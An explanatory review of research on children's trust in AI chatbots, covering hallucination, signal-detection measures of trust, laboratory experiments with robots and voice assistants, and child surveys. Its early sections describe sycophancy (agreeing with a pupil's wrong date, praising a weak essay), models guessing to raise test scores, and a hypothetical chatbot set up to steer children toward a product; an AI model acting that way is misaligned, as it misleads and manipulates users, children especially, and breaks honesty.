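# Teaching children how far to trust AI systems: what the evidence shows

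## What it means to trust an AI system the right amount

Children now ask chatbots and voice assistants many of the questions they once took to parents, teachers and reference books. Most chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of what a user types. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong, and a child who has to ask usually knows too little to tell right away. Teaching children how far to trust these answers is part of AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use and judge them. The subject draws on psychological research into whom young children believe, and on older engineering research into when operators of industrial equipment should rely on automatic aids.

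Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* that a child who trusts a chatbot too much may accept a falsehood without questioning it, while a child who trusts it too little misses out on help with learning. General suspicion protects children from falsehoods but makes them miss more of that help. A better aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable a source is on the question at hand. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that schools should make this an explicit teaching goal. They base their argument on theory and reviews of existing lessons, which leaves open whether schools can teach children to calibrate their trust.

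### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the AI system, and it depends on how often the system's answers are right, on which topics, and whether it signals its limits. Trust is an attitude in the person. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* (Ragone, Buono and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the attitude that an agent will help you reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose something. Ragone, Buono and colleagues, who built the K-AI Trust Questionnaire for children, took this definition from the automation literature. Reliance is an act, such as copying a date from a chatbot into an exercise book, which a child may do whatever he or she thinks of chatbots.

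How much people trust an AI system can differ from how much they use it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who had compared explanations written by people with explanations from an AI system. The students trusted their teaching assistants more than the AI but asked the AI more often, because it was available late at night and nobody would judge them for asking. Interviews with eight volunteers about their own habits cannot show how common this is, but they do show that it happens. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on adults taking AI advice and add that people may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, which is another reason not to infer reliance from a trust score.

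In the automation literature, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains. A child who believes any confident voice will do very well with an excellent assistant, but only by luck, so the child's trust is not warranted in this sense. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that judgements and reliance should track what a system can do under the conditions users actually face, regardless of whether overall trust is high or low. A chatbot may be excellent on capital cities and very unreliable on the birthdays of minor poets, so a single trust score cannot fit both.

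### Why wrong answers read like right ones

An LLM first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the statements in that text true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. A large model rarely gets spelling and punctuation wrong because they follow regular patterns, but it cannot predict rare, arbitrary facts in the same way because they follow none. OpenAI compares the task to guessing a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no amount of training would make possible. The result is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no source. Its fluency comes from the language patterns the model has learned, so it is not evidence that the statement is true.

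In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's account, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also asked an open model for Kalai's own birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it was known. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

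Later training should remove such errors but removes only some of them. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score, as it can a student's in an exam without negative marking. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on a set of hard factual questions show how much this can matter. One model answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The other answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The first does slightly better by the usual score, but what matters to a child reading an answer is the share of given answers that are right, which was about 24% for the first model and about 46% for the second.

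Human preferences add to the problem. Developers also tune models on ratings from people, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that these raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that they also prefer answers that agree with them. This preference is one cause of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when that is not warranted.

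Sycophancy and hallucination can produce the same false sentence, but a sycophantic answer depends on what the user seems to believe. Suppose a pupil types that the Great Fire of London was in 1766 and asks whether that is right. A system that hallucinates the date would get it wrong for anybody, while a sycophantic one would agree with this pupil but give the correct date, 1666, to a pupil who asked neutrally. Sycophancy need not involve a false fact, as when a system praises a weak essay. In deliberate persuasion, somebody has chosen the direction in advance. For example, a company might set up a chatbot to steer children towards its product. Its answers would favour the product whatever the child thought at the start, and every sentence in them might be true. Looking up the fact exposes a hallucination, and asking again without giving an opinion will often expose sycophancy, but neither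 check does much to expose persuasion that uses only the true facts that suit one side.

The chatbot-building tool that Ozturk and colleagues made for children illustrates two of these distinctions. One slider sets how sure the chatbot sounds, while a separate bar shows the underlying model's confidence in its answer. Another slider sets how the chatbot responds when the user disagrees. At one end it defers to the user, which makes it sycophantic by design, and at the other it keeps its position unless the user provides a source against it.

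### Four outcomes and two numbers

Each time a child meets an answer, there are two things to record: whether the answer was right, and whether the child accepted it.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The child accepts it | Correct acceptance (a "hit") | Overtrust (a "false alarm") |
| The child rejects it | Undertrust (a "miss") | Correct rejection |

Research on adults usually calls the two errors over-reliance and under-reliance. The labels in quotation marks come from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who receive AI advice.

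Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that the child accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the child accepts. From these come two further numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. The curve peaks at zero and positions on it are measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The same change in percentage changes z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. For example, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step in z than going from 50% to 55%.

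The formulas assume that each answer feels plausible to the child to some degree, and that the child accepts any answer above a certain cut-off. Right answers feel more plausible on average, but the plausibility of right and wrong answers follows two overlapping bell curves of the same width. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that when d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell the two kinds apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is negative when the child is generally ready to accept answers and positive when the child is generally ready to reject them. A child who accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers and a child who accepts 10% of both each have a d′ of zero and differ only in c.

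Some papers reverse the labels. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which is about designing a test of how well employees work with AI, counts a caught error as the hit. This leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. The paper also argues that a test that gives credit only for catching errors rewards suspicion, a point that applies directly to classrooms. To reward calibration, the test must include true statements, some of them surprising, and mark people down for rejecting them.

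### A lesson that halves overtrust

In a hypothetical class, pupils accept 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones before a lesson on chatbot errors. After the lesson, they accept 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 60% | 30% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.78 |
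| Response bias (c) | −0.77 | 0.14 |
| Correct decisions if the system is right 30% of the time | 55% | 67% |
| Correct decisions if it is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if it is right 90% of the time | 85% | 61% |

Overtrust has halved, from 60% of wrong answers to 30%, so a school that tested its pupils only on wrong answers would report a success. But undertrust has quadrupled, from 10% of right answers to 40%, and d′, the measure of how well pupils tell right answers from wrong ones, has fallen. If the pupils had become more cautious but were just as good at telling the two apart, they would have accepted about 69% of right answers when they accepted 30% of wrong ones. They accept 60%. The fall in d′ depends on the bell-curve model, since the simple difference between the two acceptance rates is 30 percentage points both times. By either measure, the pupils did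 not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The last three rows count a decision as correct when a pupil accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. With a system that is right half the time, pupils scored 65% both before and after the lesson because two changes cancelled out. Before the lesson, they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones but far too ready to accept. With the same discrimination (d′) and a neutral cut-off, they would have scored about 70%. After the lesson, their cut-off was close to neutral but they discriminated less well, and 65% was about the best they could score at that level of discrimination.

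The lesson does harm when the system is right nine times in ten. Out of 100 answers, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. After the lesson, pupils accept three of the wrong answers instead of six, but they also accept 27 fewer of the right ones. This particular lesson raises the share of correct decisions only when the system is wrong more often than right.

### How much doubt is useful

By the same arithmetic, a class that accepted every answer from the 90% system would decide correctly 90% of the time, more often than the invented class did before or after its lesson. So the share of correct decisions cannot be the whole goal, because it gives equal weight to accepting a false answer and rejecting a true one.

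Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best cut-off, which depends on two ratios: how common wrong answers are compared with right ones, and how much harm each kind of mistake does compared with the other. If both mistakes do equal harm, pupils with a d′ of about 1 do best by accepting nearly every answer from the 90% system. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ratios cancel and a neutral cut-off is best again. The invented class then does exactly as well after its lesson as before. So a child can reasonably doubt a chatbot about the dose of a medicine and believe it about the capital of Peru, even if it is equally reliable on both.

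Adults do not set their cut-off well. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people had first reached a different answer, they switched to the AI's in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. By the formulas above, those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and strongly reluctant to take advice. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than chance, so accepting more of its advice would have helped them.

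Pupils using a chatbot may well behave differently. The people studied were adults, mostly judging yes-or-no cases with the help of narrow prediction programs, and the rates cover only cases where the person already had an answer and the program disagreed. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Students Rely on AI?* that students often consult an AI system before they have any answer of their own, in which case they have no first answer to stick to. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people always err by trusting AI too much.

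The systems themselves also change. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2025 that even the best models were right only marginally more often than wrong on its set of hard factual questions, which is close to the coin-flip row of the table. About a year later, the firm listed a top score of 54 on an index where zero means as many right answers as wrong and declining to answer carries no penalty. The most accurate model answered 68% of the questions correctly. The firm revised the test in between, so the results are only loosely comparable, but the improvement is clear enough. Children's everyday questions are presumably easier than these, which would put the systems they use nearer the 90% row.

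A lesson that instils a fixed amount of doubt therefore goes out of date as models improve, and may go from harmless to harmful. A better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones keeps more of its value, because it helps at any level of accuracy. But that ability could also decline if the errors that remain in better models are the hardest to spot.

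## Laboratory experiments on whom young children believe

Children start to tell good sources from bad ones years before anyone teaches them about AI. Psychologists have measured this since the early 2000s with a short game about the names of things, played mostly by children between three and seven. The sources were people at first and, more recently, robots and voice assistants. The game measures selective trust, a child's preference for learning from one source over another, for instance because that source was right before.

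### The naming game

The standard experiment has two informants, meaning people or machines that tell the child something. As *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes it, both informants first name objects the child already knows. One is always right and the other always wrong, for example calling a ball a shoe. The experimenter then shows the child an unfamiliar object and asks which informant the child wants to ask about it. Each informant gives the object a different made-up name, and the experimenter asks which name the child thinks is right. A child who ignored the earlier mistakes would pick each informant about half the time. From age four, children fairly reliably pick the one who named the familiar objects correctly.

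The new names are invented, so neither is true. Researchers rightly count it as sensible to follow the informant with the better record, but the game cannot produce the hit and false-alarm rates needed to calculate d′.

Having to choose may also make children look more discerning than they are. A child who picks the better of two informants may believe neither very much, or may be ready to believe either one alone. *The quest for truth* dropped the forced choice and let children respond to a surprising claim from an experimenter. Almost all of them accepted it at first. Whether the speaker had a local or a foreign accent made a difference only later, in how the children tested the claim. Some of the experiments below therefore give each child a single informant and count how often the child accepts what it says, which is closer to what happens when a child asks a chatbot.

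### Three-year-olds and five-year-olds

*What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes a 2020 experiment by Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman of the University of Michigan. Sixty three-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between two Naos, small humanoid robots with limbs, eyes and movable heads, one purple and one orange. She asked them the names of things like a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot got every name right and the other got every name wrong. When the robots then named some blobby plastic objects, the children preferred to learn from the robot that had been accurate.

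Three-year-olds can compare the past accuracy of two robots, but they have more trouble when the accurate informant is a robot and the inaccurate one is a person. In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann and colleagues (2023) tested Canadian preschoolers with a Nao robot that named familiar objects correctly and a human who named them wrongly. Five-year-olds learned significantly more new names from the robot than from the human. Three-year-olds accepted the robot's names and the human's equally often.

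The three-year-olds may have split evenly because they were guessing, or because the robot's record favoured the robot while they also preferred to trust a human. A later pair of studies, in which the informants gestured but did not speak, favours the second explanation. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) report in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* that three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while five-year-olds sided with the robot. Between three and five, children seem to start giving accuracy more weight relative to other considerations.

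### Forgiving people and not machines

Given one informant each, young children turn out to be stricter with machines than with people. Li and Yow, in *Do children really have a trust bias?*, showed 120 children in Singapore, aged three and a half to five and a half, either a Nao or a human who named familiar objects rightly or wrongly. The children went on to reject new names from a robot that had been wrong, but not from a human who had been wrong. In the full paper, published in 2023, this leniency is confined to the younger children, as its title, which Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* quotes, makes clear. The dividing line was the median age of 4.58 years, according to Gaskell, in *Do Children Learn Effectively From Robots?*

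A larger Chinese experiment produced much the same pattern and added a voice assistant. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) randomly assigned 180 preschoolers to one of six informants, which were accurate and inaccurate versions of a voice assistant, a robot and a human. The children believed the accurate devices and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted humans, including those who had just got everything wrong. Their average age was four years and one month, which would put most of them in Li and Yow's younger group, so the two results are consistent.

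Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged three to six online videos of a human and a robot naming objects. The children mostly followed whichever had been right, and leaned towards the robot when both had been right. They judged that the unreliable human, but not the unreliable robot, did things on purpose. A child might forgive a person who calls a ball a shoe on purpose, because that person presumably knows the right word and may be playing, whereas a robot that makes the same mistake seems not to know the word. This explanation is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with evidence below that children turn against partners who openly mislead them. Still, none of these results supports the common worry that small children believe machines more readily than people whatever the machines say.

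### Does it help to look human?

A second experiment by Brink and Wellman suggests that young children's trust in a machine depends partly on whether it seems human-like. They replaced the humanoid Nao robots with two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins and spoke in the same robotic voice, which a hand "activated" by pulling a string. This time, 47 three-year-olds recognised which machine had been right but did not consistently go on to trust it. In the Nao experiment, children who believed the robots could think and decide for themselves were also more likely to favour the accurate one. Young concludes that evidence of accuracy is not enough for this age group, and that children have to see something human-like in a machine before they take its record into account.

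Other results make that hard to accept as a general rule. Baumann and colleagues repeated their experiment with a truck-shaped robot in place of the Nao, and *Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) reports that the results were similar. The four-year-olds in China also tracked the accuracy of a voice assistant. Brink and Wellman's faceless machines differed in other ways too. They did not talk with the woman and needed somebody to pull a string, so the missing face may not explain the result.

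Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, pooled 20 studies and found tentative evidence of the opposite effect, with children trusting the competence of more human-like robots less. They included only studies in which children interacted with a physically present robot, which excludes video experiments such as Brink and Wellman's. They also found that many of the studies were too small to detect the effects being tested, and the overall evidence on appearance remains inconsistent.

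What children hear about a machine may matter more than its shape, at least once they are at school. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) ran three studies with a total of 287 children aged six to nine. The children saw pictures of Nao robots that were identical except for colour. The experimenter said that one could understand and remember things, one could feel happy or sad, one could feel hunger and pain, and one could do none of these things. In the first study, children rated how much they would like to learn from each robot on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 2.25 for the robot that could understand and 1.27 for the robot with none of the abilities. When the children had to choose which robot to trust about a fact, they chose the one that could understand over the one that could feel happy or sad. On a social matter, they had no preference between the two.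 Such distinctions emerged between the ages of seven and eight and became stronger as children got older.

The children's response was more discriminating than liking anything with a face, but they had only the experimenter's description to go on. Anyone selling a chatbot can say that it understands things, and children can't learn from that description how often the chatbot is wrong.

### What the question is about

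Children also begin to take the subject of a question into account. In a study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), 40 children aged four to five and 40 aged seven to eight heard answers from a human and an unfamiliar voice assistant. With age, children came to trust the assistant more for facts and the human more for personal information about the experimenter. Girouard (2021) notes in an earlier summary of this work, *Is the Device Always Right?*, that the younger children trusted the assistant even on personal matters, which it had no obvious way of knowing. They also attributed more human-like characteristics to it.

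Children rely on an informant's accuracy less for some subjects than for the names of objects. In *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Mao (2025) tested 107 Chinese children aged four to six, who heard a Nao robot and a human contradict each other. Children preferred the accurate informant, particularly for object names. They were less sure in physical science. They tended to choose to ask the robot even when it had been inaccurate, but then accepted the human's answer.

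Young children can also accept a bad explanation from a source they trust. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (2026), children aged four to six preferred to ask a voice assistant science questions rather than ask another child, and they trusted its explanations even when these were circular. A circular explanation of rain would be that it rains because water falls from the sky. Preferring the assistant may be sensible given how much other children know about science, but it is less sensible to be satisfied with an answer that explains nothing.

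### Losing trust and regaining it

The naming game usually fixes an informant's record at the start, but real sources make mistakes after a run of right answers and sometimes recover. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, followed preschool and school-age children as they gained, lost and regained trust in a partner during play. Some played with a human and others with a humanoid robot in the same room. The researchers generally found no substantial difference between the human and robot partners.

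Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, examine much more closely how trust falls. They had 168 children aged four to seven play eight rounds of a guessing game over Zoom with a partner on video, either a Nao robot or a young woman. In each round the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, and the child could follow the suggestion or choose another name. A bell or buzzer then showed who had been right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

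In the first round, when children knew nothing about the partner, about 61% followed it, compared with the third expected by chance. Trust rose above this level only after the partner had given two correct answers. After its first mistake, 57% to 68% of each group still followed it. After its second, 7% to 43% did. By the last round, no more than a quarter of any group followed the partner.

The children did not overreact to a single error, but they responded quickly to two. Older children followed the partner less often than younger ones, even when it was giving right answers. During that period, the odds of following it were about a quarter lower with each year of age, so some of the older children's scepticism lost them points. In signal detection terms, the age difference at least partly reflected a higher cut-off for following the partner rather than better judgement.

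How the partner reacted to its own mistakes also affected children's trust. Some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some added an apology, and some boasted that they had told the child the wrong name. Children lost trust fastest in partners who misled them on purpose. Older children kept trusting an apologetic robot for longer than an apologetic human. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that they thought the robot's apology was sincere because people don't expect a machine to know that it should apologise. But makers can program a robot to apologise after every mistake, and this one got the next name wrong too, so the extra trust was misplaced.

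Brink and Wellman linked trust in an accurate robot to the belief that it can think for itself. Flanagan and colleagues found no such link. In their study, children trusted the robot more if they believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions, a belief that is at least relevant to whether they should trust it.

An experiment in Spain seems at first to contradict these findings. Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, gave booklets to 57 seven-year-olds, 57 ten-year-olds and 57 university students. Each question came with two answers, one from the participant's own science teacher and one from a specialised website. Participants first answered two hard questions, such as how many eyes a jellyfish has, and then an easy one about the sound a dog makes. For the easy question, the answer from one of the two sources was "cratting". Nearly everyone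 marked the correct answer, so they had noticed the mistake. Yet on the next two hard questions, the seven-year-olds and the university students were no less willing to choose answers from the source that had made it.

The ten-year-olds sided more often with the source that had just been wrong. This result is hard to explain and may be due to chance. The analysis treats each child's two answers as if they came from different children, which makes a chance result look more reliable than it is.

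One absurd answer is weak evidence against a teacher whom a child has known for months, and it could easily be a joke or a misprint. Most of the children in the guessing game also kept following their partner after one mistake. Guerrero and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that participants judged each answer by how plausible it sounded, ignoring who gave it and how accurate that source had been. In earlier work, a child explained accepting an invented word, "reso", by saying that the object had "reso-like" things.

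### Confidence and detail

When children don't know how accurate someone has been, they use other signs, such as confidence. In a study of 96 four- and five-year-olds, *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) found that children preferred to believe a confident person over a hesitant one. When the confident person had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, children increasingly favoured the accurate person as they got older. This change may take several years. According to the University of Montana's *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (2026), younger children tend to trust confident people even after those people have been wrong, and become more discerning by about eight.

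Young children also favor speakers who give more information, even when they can't check it. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, tested 225 children aged four to eleven in and around Paris. In the main condition, one animal character said things that were certain to be true but empty, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". Another said that a dibleur is a bird, which the children couldn't check because the word was made up. Children preferred to ask and believe the more informative character, and 98 out of 114 judged it better at explaining. They carried this preference over to new objects. The preference appeared on some measures at age four and on all of them by age five.

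In a second study with 159 children, participants thought a speaker who said that dibleurs are birds "with a very long yellow beak" knew more than one who said only that they are birds. From about age five, they thought so even when the two speakers contradicted each other. This is reasonable, since people who know a subject usually have more to say about it, but a more detailed claim can also be wrong in more ways. If dibleurs have black beaks, for example, the longer description is false even though they are still birds.

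Bernard and colleagues point out that an LLM can give informative answers on almost any subject, so it may seem highly competent before anyone has checked its answers. In people, confidence and detail are somewhat linked to knowledge, because most people hesitate and run out of things to say when they do not know. A child who has learned this from people will apply it to a chatbot, where the link is weaker.

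### Checking instead of choosing

Children who doubt a claim can check it themselves, as well as choose between informants. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) studied such checking in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*. Sixty children aged four to six played a touchscreen game in which they judged twelve statements about animals, each shown with an accurate picture. Half the children heard only true statements, while the other half heard four false ones among the twelve, such as "Zebras have red and green stripes".

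The next claim was about an alien species: "All zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses." The screen showed twenty zorpies in dark glasses. The child could tap one to take off its glasses, and after each tap could accept the claim, reject it or check another zorpie. Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average, compared with 6.63 for those who had heard some false statements.

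The averages exaggerate the difference, because a few children in the group that had heard falsehoods checked all twenty zorpies. The typical difference between the groups was about one zorpie, according to an estimate that extreme scores hardly affect. The groups still differed when the researchers capped the high scores, so the effect does not depend on those few children, but it is smaller than "three times as many checks" suggests.

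A second experiment with 62 children aged four to seven presented the statements as search results, each in a different voice, and varied the share of false ones from none to 80%. The more false statements children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, and older children adjusted more than younger ones. Because each result had a different voice, the children seem to have judged the results as a whole rather than any single speaker. This is encouraging for AI, because a chatbot may draw on many sources and a child rarely knows which.

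Checking matters only if it catches something, and every zorpie in the game did have three eyes. Orticio and colleagues therefore used simulations to ask what would have happened had the claim been false. If K of the 20 zorpies break the rule and a child checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one exception is

1 − C(20 − K, n) / C(20, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of picking b things out of a. With two exceptions among the twenty, a child who checks two zorpies has about a 19% chance of finding one, and a child who checks seven has about a 59% chance. Using the children's actual numbers of checks, the simulations showed that those who had met falsehoods would have been more likely to find an exception, whether exceptions were rare or common.

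Orticio and colleagues stress that the children investigated the claim rather than simply rejecting it. This is largely true, since 57 of the 60 children in the first experiment and 58 of the 62 in the second eventually accepted it. But three of the four who wrongly rejected it in the second experiment were among the twelve who had heard 80% falsehoods. They rejected it even though every zorpie they had looked at supported it. Three children are far too few to prove anything, but a lesson on doubt should avoid producing this result. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the people running the sessions knew which group each child was in, so the finding needs repeating.

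### Errors a child cannot see

In almost all of these experiments, children could recognise the errors unaided. Three-year-olds know what a teddy bear is, and the pictures in the zebra game showed black and white stripes. A chatbot's errors are mostly about things the child does not know, which is why the child asked. Orticio and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their own work, that errors children cannot detect will probably not make them check more.

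In Bernard and colleagues' experiment, whom children believed depended on whether they knew enough to spot a false claim. One group heard two characters talk about familiar things. One character made plainly false claims, such as that a bird is a shoe, while the other said only that a shoe is a shoe. These children preferred the second character. Children who heard about "dibleurs", an unfamiliar word, had no way to spot an error, and they preferred the character who gave more information.

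The guessing game of Flanagan and colleagues is the exception. The names in it were invented, so no child could have spotted a wrong one, but trust still collapsed because a buzzer sounded after each mistake. Children can evidently use a record of accuracy that they could not have compiled themselves, as long as somebody marks the answers, but chatbots do not signal their mistakes in this way.

The record children can compile themselves is also misleading. Suppose a girl asks a chatbot 50 questions, 20 of which she can already answer. The chatbot gets all 20 of those right, but only 24 of the other 30. She sees a perfect record, but the chatbot was wrong on a fifth of the questions she needed it for. If she reasons like a sensible five-year-old in the naming game, and trusts a source on new things because it was right about familiar ones, she will trust the chatbot too much. This reasoning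 works in the game because an informant who cannot name a ball is unlikely to know much else. LLMs fail mainly on rare facts, so their record on common ones is a poor guide to how accurate they are on the rest.

In most of these experiments, each informant was either always right or always wrong. Earlier research cited by Orticio and colleagues found that four-year-olds can also distinguish a source that is wrong 20% of the time from one that is wrong 80% of the time. To distinguish a source that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 15% of the time, children would need to see far more answers marked right or wrong than any of these games provided.

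Knowing something about the subject helps, as the children who worked with Ozturk and colleagues recognised, but a child cannot know enough about everything to check a chatbot unaided. An adult can instead point out the errors, as some workshops on AI do. It is uncertain whether seeing blatant mistakes prepares anybody to notice subtle ones. One experiment with adults suggested that it does, but Orticio and colleagues note that recent attempts to repeat it failed. Their own experiment cannot answer the question for children, because the claim about the zorpies was true and the evidence was one tap away.

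## Surveys and interviews on what children think of AI

Most school-age children have used AI systems for far longer than the few minutes a child spends with an informant in a laboratory, and researchers can ask them what they think of these systems. Questionnaires and interviews can cover topics that the naming game cannot, such as whom a teenager would consult about a health worry. But they record what children say about their trust, which may differ from what they do.

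### How many children use AI

In Australia, 78% of children aged 10 to 17 have used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. ChatGPT was by far the most common, at 70%. Only 8% have used a companion, meaning a chatbot sold as a friend or romantic partner, such as Character.AI. These figures come from *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,950 children in February and March 2026 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The survey listed apps by name and asked which ones the child had ever used.

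The newest national survey from the United States, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), gives a higher figure, 86%, but for a broader question. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, based it on answers from 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and counted the AI summaries in search results as AI. Three-quarters of the children had used those summaries, and two-thirds had used a chatbot.

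Definitions matter even more for companions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 72% said they had used one, nine times the Australian share. Its definition included ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion. Herbert and colleagues went by how each app is marketed, so a boy who talks to ChatGPT because he is lonely counts as using an assistant. This difference probably explains much of the gap, since half of the Australian children who had used assistants had done so for something personal or social, such as health advice or a chat about their interests. Confusion over the term may explain some of the rest. Robb, the American report's lead author, told Education Week (2025) that a lot of teenagers were probably using companions even if such confusion had inflated the numbers a bit.

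The 2026 American survey shows how use changes with age:

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Use some form of AI every day | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| Would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork | 14% | 25% | 38% |
| Would ask a chatbot first about their health or body | 9% | 11% | 19% |

### What they say about trust

Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that, when asked directly, half of the teenagers in the 2025 survey said they did not trust the information or advice that AI companions give. The parenting site Scary Mommy adds that 27% trusted it somewhat and 23% trusted it, and that older teenagers were less trusting. The question was about companions, however, and a teenager who distrusts Character.AI on medicine may still believe ChatGPT about the causes of the First World War.

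In 2026, Common Sense Media asked children whether AI can tell true things from false ones. Of those asked, 42% thought it could, 35% thought it could not and 23% did not know. The organisation counts "it cannot" as the right answer, and concludes that many children trust AI to always be right. The answers don't support so strong a conclusion, because a current chatbot can usually judge whether an everyday statement is true, and some children may have meant only that. The question also doesn't separate children whose trust is well calibrated from those who believe nothing a chatbot says, since the latter would also answer "it cannot". It is more telling that children who said they knew a lot about how AI works were hardly more likely than the rest to give that answer, at 37%.

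Herbert and colleagues asked how often AI had made children feel various things. Among those who had used assistants or companions, 62% had felt "reassured or proved right" at least some of the time, and 36% had felt confused. A chatbot can make children feel proved right even when they are wrong, so the 62% figure mixes correct confirmation with sycophancy in unknown proportions.

### Doctors, grown-ups and chatbots

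Most children would rather ask a person than a chatbot. Common Sense Media asked children whether they would go first to a trusted adult, a friend, a chatbot, someone else or no one. For schoolwork, 58% chose an adult and 23% a chatbot. For questions about their health or body, 73% chose an adult and 12% a chatbot, although 27% of daily AI users would start with a chatbot. Many children evidently ask a chatbot as well, since 57% of those who use AI have used it for health information or advice.

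Children's preference for people over chatbots depends a good deal on who the person is. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 to choose between pairs of advisers on their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but a grown-up over a chatbot only 60% of the time. They also chose the doctor over the grown-up 96% of the time. They seem to have cared more about expertise than about whether the adviser was human, since otherwise they should have chosen the grown-up over the chatbot about as often as they chose the doctor over it.

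When children explained their choice between the grown-up and the chatbot, 38% mentioned how credible the source was and 29% mentioned beliefs about technology. Only 19% mentioned their relationship with a person or how comfortable they would feel. As in the naming game, the children had to choose between the two, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would believe the chatbot if nobody else were there.

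In *From Efficiency to Meaning*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) held online workshops where 23 American teenagers aged 14 to 17 could explain their views at more length. They asked the teenagers to imagine that their mother had just learned she had coeliac disease, a lifelong condition managed by avoiding gluten, and to put their questions to ChatGPT. Most were willing to accept general information from it but wanted a doctor to make any diagnosis, which is sensible given the stakes.

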